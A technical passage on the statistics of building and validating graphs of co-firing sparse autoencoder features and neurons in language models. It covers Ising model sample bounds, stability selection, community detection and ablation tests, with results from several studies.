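An analyst can also test a whole group at once. Seven features form 21 pairs, so if each feature is active on 1 in 1,000 tokens, those pairs should co-activate by chance a total of 21 times in a million tokens. If the analyst named the group in advance, about 143,000 tokens without any co-activation would be significant. Correcting for all $8\times10^{27}$ possible groups of seven raises this to about 3.2 million tokens, still far below the 23 million for a single pair. Nobody could search that many groups, but shared neighbours or similar labels could suggest a short list. To keep the test valid, the analyst should draw up the list from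 one set of documents and test it on another.

A third option is to choose text in which the concept is common. If both features fire ten times as often there, the test needs a hundredth as many tokens. The selection must not depend on the features being tested, and the result applies to the chosen text rather than to text in general.

### Sample sizes that suffice in theory

Statisticians have proved how many samples are enough to recover an entire Ising graph. Ravikumar, Wainwright and Lafferty (2010), in *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression*, analysed the nodewise method with an L1 penalty. They showed that it recovers the graph with high probability if

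$$N > L\,d^3 \ln m \qquad\text{and}\qquad |J_{ij}| \ge c\,\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln m}{N}} \;\text{ for every true link}$$

Here $m$ is the number of variables, $d$ is the largest number of neighbours any variable has, and $L$ and $c$ depend on the model but not on its size.

Because the required number of samples grows with the logarithm of the number of features, going from 64 features to 32,768 multiplies it by only 2.5, while doubling the largest number of neighbours multiplies it by eight. In simulations with 64, 100 and 225 variables, the success rates for different graph sizes lined up once Ravikumar and colleagues divided the number of samples by $\ln m$. They describe star-shaped graphs, in which every link meets at one hub, as among the hardest for their method at a given number of links. A general feature linked to hundreds of specific ones is such a hub.

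The theorem has two conditions that dictionary features may not meet. A variable's true neighbours cannot be too redundant, and its non-neighbours cannot be too predictable from those neighbours. The second condition is called incoherence. Roughly, if we predict a non-neighbour from the neighbours by weighted regression, the absolute values of the coefficients must sum to less than 1, so two coefficients of 0.6 would violate it.

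A near-copy of a neighbour can satisfy the rule and still increase the number of samples needed. If its coefficients add up to 0.95, the smallest penalty the theorem allows is 39 times as large as in the best case, where they are zero. Detecting a coupling of the same size then takes about 1,500 times as many samples.

The model also has no biases, so each variable is on half of the time. The constant $c$ is inversely proportional to a measure of how informative each sample is about the couplings. That measure can be as high as 1 for balanced variables, but extending its definition to a feature that fires on one token in 1,000 gives at most 0.004. The theorem's sample sizes are therefore of little use for rare features.

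Wu, Sanghavi and Dimakis (2018), in *Sparse Logistic Regression Learns All Discrete Pairwise Graphical Models*, removed the incoherence condition and allowed biases. Their guarantee depends on the model's width $w$, the largest value of $|h_i| + \sum_j |J_{ij}|$ for any variable. To estimate every coupling to within $\epsilon$, it is enough to have samples in proportion to

$$\frac{w^2\,e^{12w}\,\ln m}{\epsilon^4}$$

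The exponential $e^{12w}$ is very large when features fire rarely. A feature with no neighbours and firing rate $p$ has a bias of size $\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, so $e^{12w}$ is at least about $1/p^6$, which is $10^{18}$ for a firing rate of 1 in 1,000.

*Estimating Ising Models in Total Variation Distance* (2025) describes how the sample requirement fell from doubly exponential in the number of neighbours, for a 2015 algorithm, to singly exponential for later ones. *Computationally sufficient statistics for Ising models* (Jayakumar, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for a related estimator that grows as $e^{8w}$, which lowers the factor for the same rare feature to $10^{12}$.

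Both factors are far larger than the million tokens needed for one chance co-activation. They are safe upper limits for the worst model of a given width, not estimates of what a typical pair requires. But rarer features unavoidably need more data. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about variables with $k$ possible values. If a dependence involves only a few pairs of values, detecting it takes on the order of $k^2$ samples, because each pair seldom occurs.

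Jayakumar and colleagues also consider whether one can discard the tokens and keep only summary counts. Firing rates and pairwise co-activation rates determine every coupling in principle, but computing the couplings from these rates is computationally hard in general. Their method also uses counts for larger sets of variables, whose size grows in proportion to the width. A table of pair counts is enough for phi or partial correlation, but an analyst who plans to fit an Ising model should keep the sparse codes.

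### Limits that apply to every method

Better algorithms can reduce these requirements only so far. Santhanam and Wainwright (2009), in *Information-theoretic limits of selecting binary graphical models in high dimensions*, proved lower bounds that hold for any method, however much computation it uses. If the weakest coupling in the graph has size $J_{\min}$, any method will fail at least half the time on some graph when

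$$N \le \frac{\ln m}{2\,J_{\min}\tanh J_{\min}}$$

When couplings are weak, the number of samples the estimates need is proportional to $1/J_{\min}^2$, where $J_{\min}$ is the strength of the weakest coupling. For 32,768 balanced variables, they need about 520 samples when $J_{\min}$ is 0.1 and about 52,000 when it is 0.01.

Strong couplings can also make the graph harder to recover. Suppose two links, each with a coupling of 3, connect three variables. All three agree in 99.5% of samples whichever pair is unlinked, so the three possible graphs produce almost the same data. More generally, Santhanam and Wainwright show that the required number of samples can grow exponentially with a variable's total coupling to its neighbours. By their formula, graphs of 32,768 variables with couplings of 1 can require about 20,000 samples if each variable has up to 40 neighbours, and about 4.5 million if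 each has up to 60.

These worst cases matter less for finding groups than for recovering exact graphs. The exponential bound comes from sets of variables in which every pair is linked except one, where it is hard to tell which link is missing. A community detection algorithm would probably group the same variables together whichever link was missing. Dense groups of co-firing features may therefore be easy to find even when it is impossible to determine exactly which features within them are linked.

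### Lessons from gene networks

Geneticists have long worked with fewer samples than variables. Peng and colleagues, for example, built a network of 1,217 genes from 244 breast tumours. But a tumour is more informative than a token in one respect, because most genes have a measurable level in every tumour. Two features that each fire on one token in 1,000 would fire together by chance about 244 times in 244 million tokens.

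One common remedy is shrinkage, which Schäfer and Strimmer applied to gene networks in 2005. Krämer, Schäfer and Boulesteix (2009), in *Regularized estimation of large-scale gene association networks using graphical Gaussian models*, describe the method. It mixes the sample correlation matrix $\hat R$ with the identity matrix $I$, which has no correlations:

$$\hat R_{\lambda} = \lambda I + (1-\lambda)\hat R$$

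This multiplies every correlation by $1-\lambda$. It also guarantees that the matrix has an inverse, because an eigenvalue of zero becomes $\lambda$. A formula estimates the best $\lambda$ from the data, which avoids refitting the model at many penalty strengths.

Shrinkage reduces noise but introduces bias. In the one-topic example, shrinking all the correlations by 10% raises the partial correlation of A and B given T from 0 to 0.05.

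Krämer and colleagues compared shrinkage with four regression methods on simulated networks of 100 genes, using 25 to 200 samples. In sparse networks, the lasso found many of the true links but also too many false ones. Shrinkage, ridge regression (which penalises squared coefficients) and partial least squares selected too few links, even with more samples than genes. The adaptive lasso, which runs a second lasso with lighter penalties on the links that looked strong in the first, selected fewer links than the lasso but more than the other three methods. In denser networks, the differences largely disappeared.

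The balance between missed and false links also depends on how each method selects links. The two lasso methods used the penalties that gave the best predictions, which tends to include unnecessary links. The other three used a test with an adjustable false discovery rate, the expected share of false links among those selected.

On a dataset with 3,883 genes, shrinkage took about two minutes, the lasso 17 hours and the adaptive lasso three and a half days. Shrinkage also gave the most stable networks when Krämer and colleagues removed a tenth of the samples. Its speed and stability make it a useful baseline for graphs of SAE features, although it shares the problems of any linear method on data that are mostly zeros.

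### Stability selection

Another approach is to check whether a link keeps appearing when the data change. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) proposed running a selection method on many random subsamples and keeping the results that recur most often. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) reports that they recommended using about 100 subsamples and setting $\pi$, the share of subsamples in which a result must appear, between 0.6 and 0.9. The nodewise-lasso study of SAE features used the same basic idea with 30 resamples.

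The advantage over an informal check is a bound on the expected number of false links, $E(V)$. If each half-sample selects $q$ links on average from $M$ possible pairs,

$$E(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,M}$$

A dictionary of 32,768 features has 537 million pairs. At a threshold of 0.9, the analyst can select about 20,700 links per half-sample and expect at most one false link. This gives an average of just over one neighbour per feature. Accepting up to 100 expected false links raises the limit to about 207,000 links, or about 13 neighbours per feature.

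The bound assumes that every false link is equally likely to be selected. A single penalty for the whole dictionary violates this assumption, because it favours pairs of common features. False links between common features could then recur much more often than the bound allows. Grouping pairs by firing rate and applying the procedure separately to each group would come closer to satisfying the assumption.

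Near-duplicate features create the opposite error, a missed link. Suppose feature B is linked to a concept that two near-identical features represent, and the lasso picks one of them roughly at random in each subsample. Each link then appears in about half the subsamples and falls below a threshold of 0.6, even though B is linked to one of the two in every subsample. Merging near-duplicates before fitting avoids this.

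*Variable selection with error control* (2011) introduced a variant that randomly splits the data into two halves and uses both, as described in *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022). The error bound holds even with a single pair of halves, though more pairs give a finer estimate of how often each link appears. For methods whose running time is proportional to the number of tokens, fitting a hundred half-samples takes roughly fifty times as much computation as fitting the full dataset once.

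### Tokens from the same document

The calculations so far treat tokens as independent, but tokens from one document share a topic, an author and often whole phrases. This kind of dependence can badly mislead a sparse method, as it did with gene data. Krämer and colleagues studied six real datasets, two of which contained repeated measurements over time. The lasso methods selected fewer links than the alternatives on the other four datasets, but on these two they produced very dense graphs, one with more than half of all possible links. The methods that estimated their baseline from the data were less affected.

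Text has the same problem because co-activations come in bursts. If document $d$ contains $b_d$ co-activations of a pair, the effective number is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_d b_d\big)^2}{\sum_d b_d^2}$$

Suppose a pair has 100 co-activations, 60 of them in one long article and the other 40 in 40 different documents. The effective number of co-activations is 2.7, which raises the standard error of the log odds ratio from about 0.1 to about 0.6. The rule of thumb that a link needs at least ten co-activations is therefore safer if they must come from at least ten different documents.

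Bursts make exclusion harder to establish too. If two unrelated features each appear in 1% of a corpus's 1,000-token documents and fire on 10% of the tokens there, each still fires on one token in 1,000 overall, and they still co-activate once per million tokens on average. But those co-activations come about ten at a time, from the one document in 10,000 that contains both features. The analyst needs enough text to expect 23 such documents, so showing exclusion takes about 230 million tokens instead of 23 million.

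The number of documents can thus matter more than the number of tokens. Bhalla and colleagues collected their 500 million training tokens in about 122,000 sequences of 4,096 tokens each. For a feature that follows the topic of a whole sequence, the real sample size is closer to 122,000 than to 500 million.

Resampling by document gives more reliable standard errors. The analyst draws documents at random with replacement, keeps all the tokens in each one, and recalculates the firing rates, counts and couplings. The standard deviation of the results over a few hundred repetitions estimates the standard error. If refitting the whole graph is too slow, the analyst can recalculate only the pairs in a proposed group. Copies of the same page, or pages built from the same template, should be drawn as one unit.

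Stability selection should likewise split the data by document rather than by token. If one article supplies 60 co-activations, a random split of tokens puts about 30 in each half, and the link looks stable. A split by document puts all 60 in the same half, so the link appears in only about half of the subsamples, and a threshold of 0.6 or more will usually remove it.

In null trials, shuffling a feature's activations across individual tokens breaks up its bursts, which makes chance co-activations look more regular than they are. If the windows are of equal length, the analyst can instead move each feature's entire record for one document to another. This keeps the bursts but removes the relation to other features.

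The extended BIC also overstates the evidence for a coupling when tokens are dependent. If co-activations come in bursts of ten, the gain in log-likelihood from adding a coupling can be about ten times too large, while the criterion's penalty barely changes. The theorems on sample size assume independent samples, so they do not resolve this. Ravikumar and colleagues suspected that similar results would hold for weakly dependent samples but left the question open. Jayakumar and colleagues mention later algorithms for variables observed as they change over time, a setting closer to text.

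### What screening and subsets give up

Testing fewer pairs saves little data. If a screen keeps 200 candidates per feature, about 3.3 million pairs remain, and showing exclusion takes 18 expected co-activations instead of 23. Testing all pairs of only 1,000 features still takes 16. The screen saves data only if it uses different documents from the final test. Otherwise some surviving pairs are ones that looked strong by chance in the same documents, and the correction must still cover all 537 million pairs.

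Choosing common features reduces the number of tokens needed much more than choosing fewer features does, because that number depends on the square of the firing rate. But this leaves out rare features, which may include most members of the small groups one hopes to find. Any omitted feature can also be a hidden cause of links among the remaining ones.

Beinrucker, Dogan and Blanchard (2014) suggest drawing random samples of both observations and variables for each fit in *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates*. For a dictionary, this would reduce the memory each fit needs. But if every fit includes a tenth of the features, a given pair appears together in only one fit in a hundred. A false link caused by a shared topic would also survive in most of those fits, since the topic feature would be missing from 90% of them. Including general features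 in every fit would reduce this problem, but it would require deciding beforehand which features are general.

Another option is to keep all the features but fit fewer couplings. A million tokens contain about 64 million firings, far fewer than the 537 million couplings in the full model. Carcamo and colleagues warn that matching too many statistics in a finite sample leads to overfitting. They suggest adding statistics one at a time, each time choosing the one that lowers the model's entropy most. In their three-variable example, with couplings of 3, −2 and 1, matching the two most informative correlations almost reproduced the true distribution.

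That order of selection strongly favours features that fire together. Take two features that each fire on one token in 1,000. If they share half of their tokens, adding their correlation to a model of independent features lowers the entropy about 2,900 times as much as it would if they never fired together. A greedy search would therefore add thousands of links between features that fire together before it linked features that don't, such as those for Monday and Tuesday.

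## From a graph of features to tested groups

With any estimator, an analyst still has to divide the resulting graph into candidate groups. This step can add errors, because grouping algorithms return groups even when the graph has none. The groups also describe only which features fire together. To learn whether the features in a group serve a computation together, researchers have to change their activations and measure the effect on the model's output.

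### Modularity and the Louvain method

Community detection looks for sets of features with more link weight between them than chance would produce. The most common score for a division of the graph is its modularity:

$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{W_c}{W} - \gamma\left(\frac{D_c}{2W}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $W$ is the total weight of all links, and $W_c$ is the weight of those inside community $c$. $D_c$ is the sum of the link weights of $c$'s members, so internal links count twice. The second term is the share of weight that would fall inside $c$ if links joined features at random while each feature kept its total weight. The resolution parameter $\gamma$ is 1 in the original definition.

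Suppose six features form two triangles joined by a single link, and all seven links have weight 1. Each triangle has $W_c = 3$ and $D_c = 7$, so treating the triangles as two communities gives $Q = 0.36$, compared with 0 when all six features are one community.

The Louvain method, which Bhalla and colleagues applied to Ising couplings, starts with every feature in its own community. It moves one feature at a time to the neighbouring community that raises $Q$ most, until no move raises it further. It then treats each community as a single node and repeats the process. The result depends on the order it visits the features, so it is worth running the method several times and trusting only groupings that usually recur. Louvain can also return a community whose parts have no link to one another. The Leiden algorithm, published in 2019, adds a step that prevents this.

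### Small groups in a large graph

Modularity tends to merge small groups when the graph is large. Merging communities $a$ and $b$ raises $Q$ if the link weight between them is greater than chance predicts:

$$W_{ab} > \gamma\,\frac{D_a D_b}{2W}$$

The right-hand side shrinks as the rest of the graph grows. Suppose seven day features are all linked to one another, and so are seven colour features. One link joins the two groups, and each group has one further link to the rest of the graph, so $D_a = D_b = 44$. With $\gamma = 1$, the two groups merge once the whole graph has more than 968 links, even though only one of the 49 possible links between them exists.

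These graphs are much larger than that. In the forum study of a Gemma Scope SAE, 57,047 links appeared in at least two resamples. In a graph of that size, maximizing modularity would merge two fully linked groups of up to 18 features each if a single stray link joined them.

Raising $\gamma$ separates small groups but breaks up large ones. At $\gamma = 60$, the days and colours stay apart in a graph of 57,047 links, but a fully linked group of 45 or more features splits even if it has no links to anything else.

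The Constant Potts Model is an alternative score that avoids this dependence on the size of the graph. For communities with $n_c$ members, it maximises

$$\sum_c \left[W_c - \gamma\,\frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{2}\right]$$

Two communities merge only if the average weight over all pairs between them exceeds $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the days and colours stay separate in a graph of any size, because the average weight between them is 1/49.

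One resolution may still not suit every group, since some are more tightly linked than others. Partial correlations weaken as a group grows. In the earlier example, they were 0.10 in a group of ten and 0.01 in a group of a hundred, so setting $\gamma$ to 0.05 would keep the smaller group together but break up the larger one. Analysts therefore often run the algorithm at several resolutions.

### Negative links and shared members

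Modularity handles negative links poorly because its chance term is designed for positive weights. A feature with one coupling of +0.5 and another of −0.5 has a total weight of zero, as if it had no links. One remedy is to score negative links separately, so that a division scores higher when it places mutually exclusive features in different communities. This would put the feature for each day of the week in its own community.

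Taking absolute values, as Bhalla and colleagues do, keeps the days together, but it also joins features whose negative link has another cause, such as a general feature and the specific one that has absorbed some of its tokens. An analyst who uses absolute values should then check the signs within each group to see which relation they suggest.

Louvain and Leiden assign every feature to exactly one community, even though a feature for the 1980s, for example, might belong with both features for dates and features for pop music. Some methods group the links instead of the features, so a feature can belong to every group that contains one of its links. Pooling the communities from several resolutions also allows some overlap.

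### Groups in graphs that have none

High modularity is weak evidence of groups. Suppose 100 features form a ring, each linked only to its two neighbours. Cutting the ring into ten arcs of ten features gives a modularity of 0.8, even though no part of the ring differs from any other. Random graphs can also have high modularity. If features have four random links each on average, the best division typically has a modularity of around 0.5.

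The score therefore needs a comparison graph. One option is to rewire the links at random while keeping each feature's number of links, then run the same algorithm on the result. If the real graph scores no higher, its communities reflect only which features have many links. A stricter option is to extend the null trials described earlier by repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of penalty and resolution, on shuffled data.

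Xu made this kind of comparison for attention heads in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. Communities of heads fitted to natural text matched known types of head no better than chance (a score of 0.006). Xu then divided the 2,000 text examples into four sets by their route through the model and fitted each set separately. The best set scored 0.191. Choosing the best of four favours lucky results, so Xu repeated the procedure with ten random divisions of the same examples. Their best scores averaged 0.085 and never exceeded 0.151. The routes therefore carried some information, but random divisions produced nearly half of the 0.191 score on average.

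### Necessary, sufficient and specific

A group that passes such a comparison reflects a real statistical pattern but may have no function. The usual next step is ablation, removing the group's contribution and measuring the change in the model's output. The group is necessary for a computation if removing it disrupts the computation, and sufficient if keeping it preserves the computation when the other candidate parts are removed.

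An ablation that harms performance does not identify the full mechanism, because removing only some of the relevant units can be enough to cause harm, as *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out. The damage may also have little to do with the proposed function. The paper suggests that a few outlier neurons, whose removal harms the model in general, can explain an earlier report of a "language network". Similarly, *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling 1% of a layer's neurons did the most damage when the neurons were chosen using the graph's structure, but damage alone does not show what those neurons compute.

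Good controls address both problems. Hoang and colleagues removed sets of SAE features thought to support a task, then removed random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly their features fire. In every case, removing the chosen set lowered accuracy more than removing the random sets did on average. A second control measures the effect of removal on other tasks. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the neurons most important for language tasks in a Qwen model lowered accuracy on those tasks by 19.6 percentage points and on other tasks by only 0.4.

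The right intervention also depends on the kind of group being tested. Features that combine can be removed together. Removing a group of alternatives, such as the seven days, usually removes only the one that is active, so it doesn't test the other six. A better test is to replace Monday's activation with Tuesday's and check whether the model's answers change to match.

### Features that fire together within a prompt

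In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested groups of SAE features both by removing them and by replacing them. They used Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 16,384 features per layer. Each prompt contained a few worked examples followed by a query about a relation of some concept, such as the capital city (relation) of China (concept).

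They built each graph from a single prompt. In each layer, they kept every feature that was among the five most active on any token. They linked two features in adjacent layers if their activations correlated above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens, then deleted features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in general text. They treated each connected piece of the remaining graph as a candidate group, so they didn't need community detection.

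A correlation above 0.9 is fairly easy to reach on these prompts because they are only about 30 tokens long. Two features that each fire on a single token have a correlation of exactly 1 if they fire on the same token. The word "China" appears once, so features specific to it tend to form one group even if they respond to different aspects of the word. Ablating the groups showed that, for most prompts, only two or three had a large effect on the output.

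Removing the China group made the model answer with capitals of other countries. To steer the model, Deng and colleagues removed the group for the concept or relation in the prompt and amplified a group for a different one. With China's group removed and Nigeria's amplified, the model answered "English" when asked for China's language. The table gives how often the model produced the intended new answer:

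| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation of words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transformation of verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

Steering worked much less well for verbs. Steering towards "give the first letter" worked 81% of the time, but steering towards synonyms, antonyms or the past tense never worked. Steering with the verb "possess" succeeded only 6% of the time. When steered towards the past tense of "sink", the model sometimes produced "sought" or "slid", so the group for "sink" may represent words that begin with "s".

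The verb groups were also less specific. Removing groups for country facts left accuracy at 93% on translation and 100% on verbs. Removing verb groups lowered accuracy to 73% on countries and 64% on translation. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may carry relations such as the past tense, in which case groups of these features would not capture them well.

On country facts, the full groups beat the single most influential feature, which succeeded 83%, 83% and 75% of the time for the three kinds of change. This is good evidence that several features contribute to the model's output, but weaker evidence for choosing them by co-activation, because any sensible method of adding relevant features might have helped.

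The researchers also chose the groups by hand, partly by checking how removing them changed the model's answers, and they merged several groups for translation and verbs. The steering prompts were worded differently from the prompts that produced the graph, which makes the success rates more convincing. But the results show only that the candidates include useful groups, not that the graph alone can identify them.

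### Neurons that matter for the same predictions

A larger study by Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, used neither an SAE nor hand-picked tasks. It grouped the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, the individual units in the model's feed-forward layers (14,336 per layer). Interest in neurons revived in late 2026, when Nick Cammarata argued that neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things are often generalising across related patterns. If so, there is less reason to use a dictionary at all.

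They linked neurons that matter for the same predictions instead of neurons that fire together. For each of ten million prompts, they scored every neuron by

$$a = \left|\,h\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial h}\,\right|$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation on the last token and $\hat y$ is the model's most likely next token. This estimates how much the prediction would change if the neuron were set to zero. They kept the top five neurons in each layer, counted how often each pair appeared together, and converted the count into a z-score, which measures how far it exceeds the number expected from the two neurons' frequencies. Links required at least five joint appearances and a z-score of at least 8.

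For rare neurons, a z-score of the usual form is about $\phi\sqrt N$, where $\phi$ is the correlation between the two neurons' appearances and $N$ is the number of prompts. The graph therefore shows marginal associations, like one built from raw co-activation counts, although it counts a different event. With ten million prompts, a z-score of 8 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.0025.

Shilov and colleagues ran Leiden with the Constant Potts Model at six resolutions and pooled the results. The best single resolution explained 5.7% of held-out prompts, while all six together explained 10.3%, so different groups need different resolutions.

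#### Three tests for each group

"Explained" means passing three tests. Each one compares the model's original next-token distribution $p$ with the distribution $q$ after an ablation, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

This is zero if nothing changes. If the model was originally certain of one word, a divergence of 0.7 means that the word's probability has fallen to 50%, and 0.2 means that it has fallen to 82%. A group passes on a given prompt and set of layers if:

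- removing the group gives a divergence of at least 0.7 (necessity)
- removing all other neurons in those layers, apart from a few that are almost always important, gives at most 0.2 (sufficiency)
- removing the group and those other neurons together gives at least 0.7 (layer necessity)

Without the third test, a group would look sufficient in any layer that the prediction did not need. Sufficiency is also limited to the chosen layers. Attention and the other feed-forward layers keep working normally, so even a group that passes explains only part of a prediction.

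#### Six neurons for words after "an"

One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model more likely to follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. The model continued "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential" when the group was intact and with "crucial" when it was removed.

The researchers tested the six neurons on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", chosen without regard to whether the group mattered on them. Removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. When the researchers kept only the six and four others that are almost always important, removing the remaining 86,006 neurons in those layers, the median divergence was 0.053.

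On 100 prompts where the group passed the tests, they also tried all 64 subsets of its six neurons, with the other neurons in those layers removed. The average divergence was 0.06 with all six present and 4.56 with none. Removing any one neuron left it between 0.06 and 0.07. The strongest neuron restored most of the prediction by itself, but the other five could replace it, so removing the neurons only one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered. By contrast, in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one of the seven neurons raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

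#### How much the groups explain

The 10.3% figure counts a prompt if a group explains at least one layer's contribution. It falls to 8.7% when the threshold is four layers and to 3.3% when it is twelve. Many of the groups do simple things. Of the groups that the researchers classified, 42% involve common phrases such as "each other", and another 20% hold down the probability of a particular word.

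On each prompt, Shilov and colleagues took the ordered list of layers containing a group's neurons and tested every unbroken stretch of it. With so many attempts, some groups will pass by luck. To measure this, they shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, keeping each group's size and layers the same. In a smaller experiment with one million prompts, the shuffled groups explained 2.9% of prompts and the real ones 9.9%. The grouping therefore adds a good deal, but shuffled groups of the same neurons still achieve more than a quarter of the real groups' coverage.

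### Lessons from perturbing genes and neurons

Biologists have compared inferred networks with independent evidence for much longer. In the DREAM5 challenge, run in 2010 and published in 2012, teams received gene-expression data and a list of genes that might regulate others. The organisers withheld the known links. According to *TIGRESS*, one network was simulated and others came from *E. coli* and yeast.

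*Data- and knowledge-based modeling of gene regulatory networks* reports that no method was best throughout the DREAM challenges, but that pooling the predictions of many methods did about as well as the best individual entries. Even pooled predictions were much better on simulated data than on real cells. *ComHub* combined 35 DREAM5 entries to estimate how many genes each regulator controls, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the truth for the simulated network but only 0.38 for *E. coli*. Success on artificial shapes, such as the 48 that Bhalla and colleagues used, may likewise be weak evidence that a method will work on real SAE features.

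BEELINE, a 2020 benchmark for single-cell data, tested methods including partial correlation, mutual information and decision trees, as *EnsInfer* describes. Its seven real datasets, listed in *Improved gene regulatory network inference from single cell data with dropout augmentation*, come from human and mouse cells and, as *PSGRN* notes, contain no interventions. BEELINE's reference links come from databases and from experiments that record where regulatory proteins bind to DNA. One of the databases lists functional associations that need not involve regulation, so a method can score well against it by finding related genes without finding which one controls the other. Judging SAE groups by whether their labels match has the same weakness.

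Scores on such benchmarks mean little without the chance level. If 2% of candidate links are real, links picked at random are right 2% of the time. A method that is right 6% of the time triples that rate, but 94% of the links it picks are still wrong.

CausalBench evaluates inferred links using experiments that suppress individual genes. In its first evaluation, methods that used the intervention data generally did no better than methods that used only observational data, although they had done better on synthetic data. Intervention data therefore helps only if the method can use it well at that scale.

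In the most complete perturbation experiment on a nervous system, *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) stimulated neurons one at a time in 113 worms while recording the others. They covered 23,433 pairs, or 66% of those possible in the head. Only 6% of these met their strict standard for a functional connection. Left–right partners, whose activity is known to be correlated, were eight times as likely to meet it as random pairs.

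The worm's wiring diagram is known, but a simulation based on it had a negative $R^2$, meaning that it predicted the responses worse than using the average response for every pair. Adjusting the strengths and signs of the known connections to fit the data helped only a little. Part of the reason is that neurons also communicate by releasing molecules that diffuse to cells with no direct connection. The measured responses predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did. Randi and colleagues also required positive evidence before calling a pair unconnected, and left many pairs undecided. A sparse feature graph could also separate unconnected pairs from undecided ones, since a missing link often means only that there was too little text to decide.

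### What ablation can miss

Redundancy is the most common reason an ablation misleads. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied how GPT-2 chooses a name to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to". Removing a feature for the correct name lowered the model's preference for that name by an average of 0.67 logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities), with almost no effect on other prompts. The paper concludes that such features contribute to the answer but are not necessary for it, because the network can reach the same result in other ways.

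A joint effect can therefore be larger or smaller than the sum of the separate ones. For the six "an" neurons, the increases in divergence from removing each neuron alone sum to less than about 0.1, while removing all six at once increases it by 4.5. In the earlier example of two features with cancelling effects, removing either one changes the output but removing both does not. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes removing different subsets of a prompt's most active features, with everything else held fixed, and measuring how much of the response is additive. This is a useful check on a proposed group because features that only share a topic should have roughly additive effects, unless they also feed into the same later computation.

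An ablation can also push the model into a state it never reaches on real text. *Modular Cognitive Architecture* raises this problem for zero ablation and for mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average. It prefers counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a contrasting input. Zero is a natural value for a single SAE feature, since the feature is off on most tokens. But zeroing a whole group can create a combination that never occurs, such as a general weekday feature being active without a feature for any particular day. Amplifying features, as Deng and colleagues did, carries a similar risk. They also replaced each layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, which discards whatever the SAE failed to capture. Hoang and colleagues avoided this by adding the reconstruction error back.

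In a TopK SAE, features compete for a limited number of active slots, which makes it harder to measure one feature's effect on others. If removing a group weakens a later feature, another feature just below the cutoff can replace it. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found that predictions of feature activations after an intervention became far more accurate when the method reselected the top $k$ features by their predicted new scores. A graph that includes only the features active before the intervention omits those that become active after it.

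### Do conditional graphs predict interventions better?

The case for partial correlations and Ising couplings would be much stronger if interventions showed that conditionally linked features work together more than features with high raw co-activation do. No published test appears to make this comparison on SAE features, though several studies come close.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, compared raw counts with ablations in Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. After removing SAE features in one layer, Kendiukhov recorded which features in a later layer changed. Between 91% and 95% of the affected features also had links in a graph based on PMI, which the paper takes as validation of both methods. But the PMI graph had links to almost every feature:

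| Layers | Share of affected features with PMI links | Share of all features with PMI links |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 90.6% | 89.0% |
| 5 to 11 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 11 to 17 | 91.7% | 91.3% |

A random set of features would have matched almost as well. The two graphs also started from different features in the earlier layer, so the comparison could not test whether any particular PMI link predicts an effect.

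In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used a linear regression on natural prompts to predict how removing a single feature would change the probability of the model's answer. When removing a feature had an effect, the regression predicted the right direction only 17–35% of the time, while predictions from the model's gradients were right 91–97% of the time. The regression's rate is below 50% probably in part because it often predicts no change, for instance when a feature acts at an earlier token than the one the regression reads.

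Guo and colleagues also prove that observations cannot determine the effect of an edit that moves activations in a direction in which they never vary across natural prompts. In their evaluation, nearly all of a typical edit lay outside the directions of natural variation, though partly because each set of comparable prompts had at most eleven members. The theorem applies to conditional statistics as well as raw ones, so conditioning can help researchers choose which features to test, but they still need to run the tests.

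Shilov and colleagues provide similar evidence for groups. When they selected each layer's top five neurons by activation alone, ignoring the gradient, the resulting groups explained 2.5–2.7% of prompts. Shuffled groups explained slightly more, 2.9%, but had the advantage of using neurons already known to matter. Grouping units by their estimated effects worked much better than grouping them by activity. The gradient requires only one backward pass per prompt, so one could build a graph of SAE features the same way.

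Xu's study is the only one of these to ablate groups found with an Ising model. In two ordinary language models and the mixture-of-experts model, Xu removed one community of attention heads and compared the damage with that from five random sets of the same size. Higher loss means worse predictions:

| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss, Ising group | Average change, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
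| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE, natural | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 |

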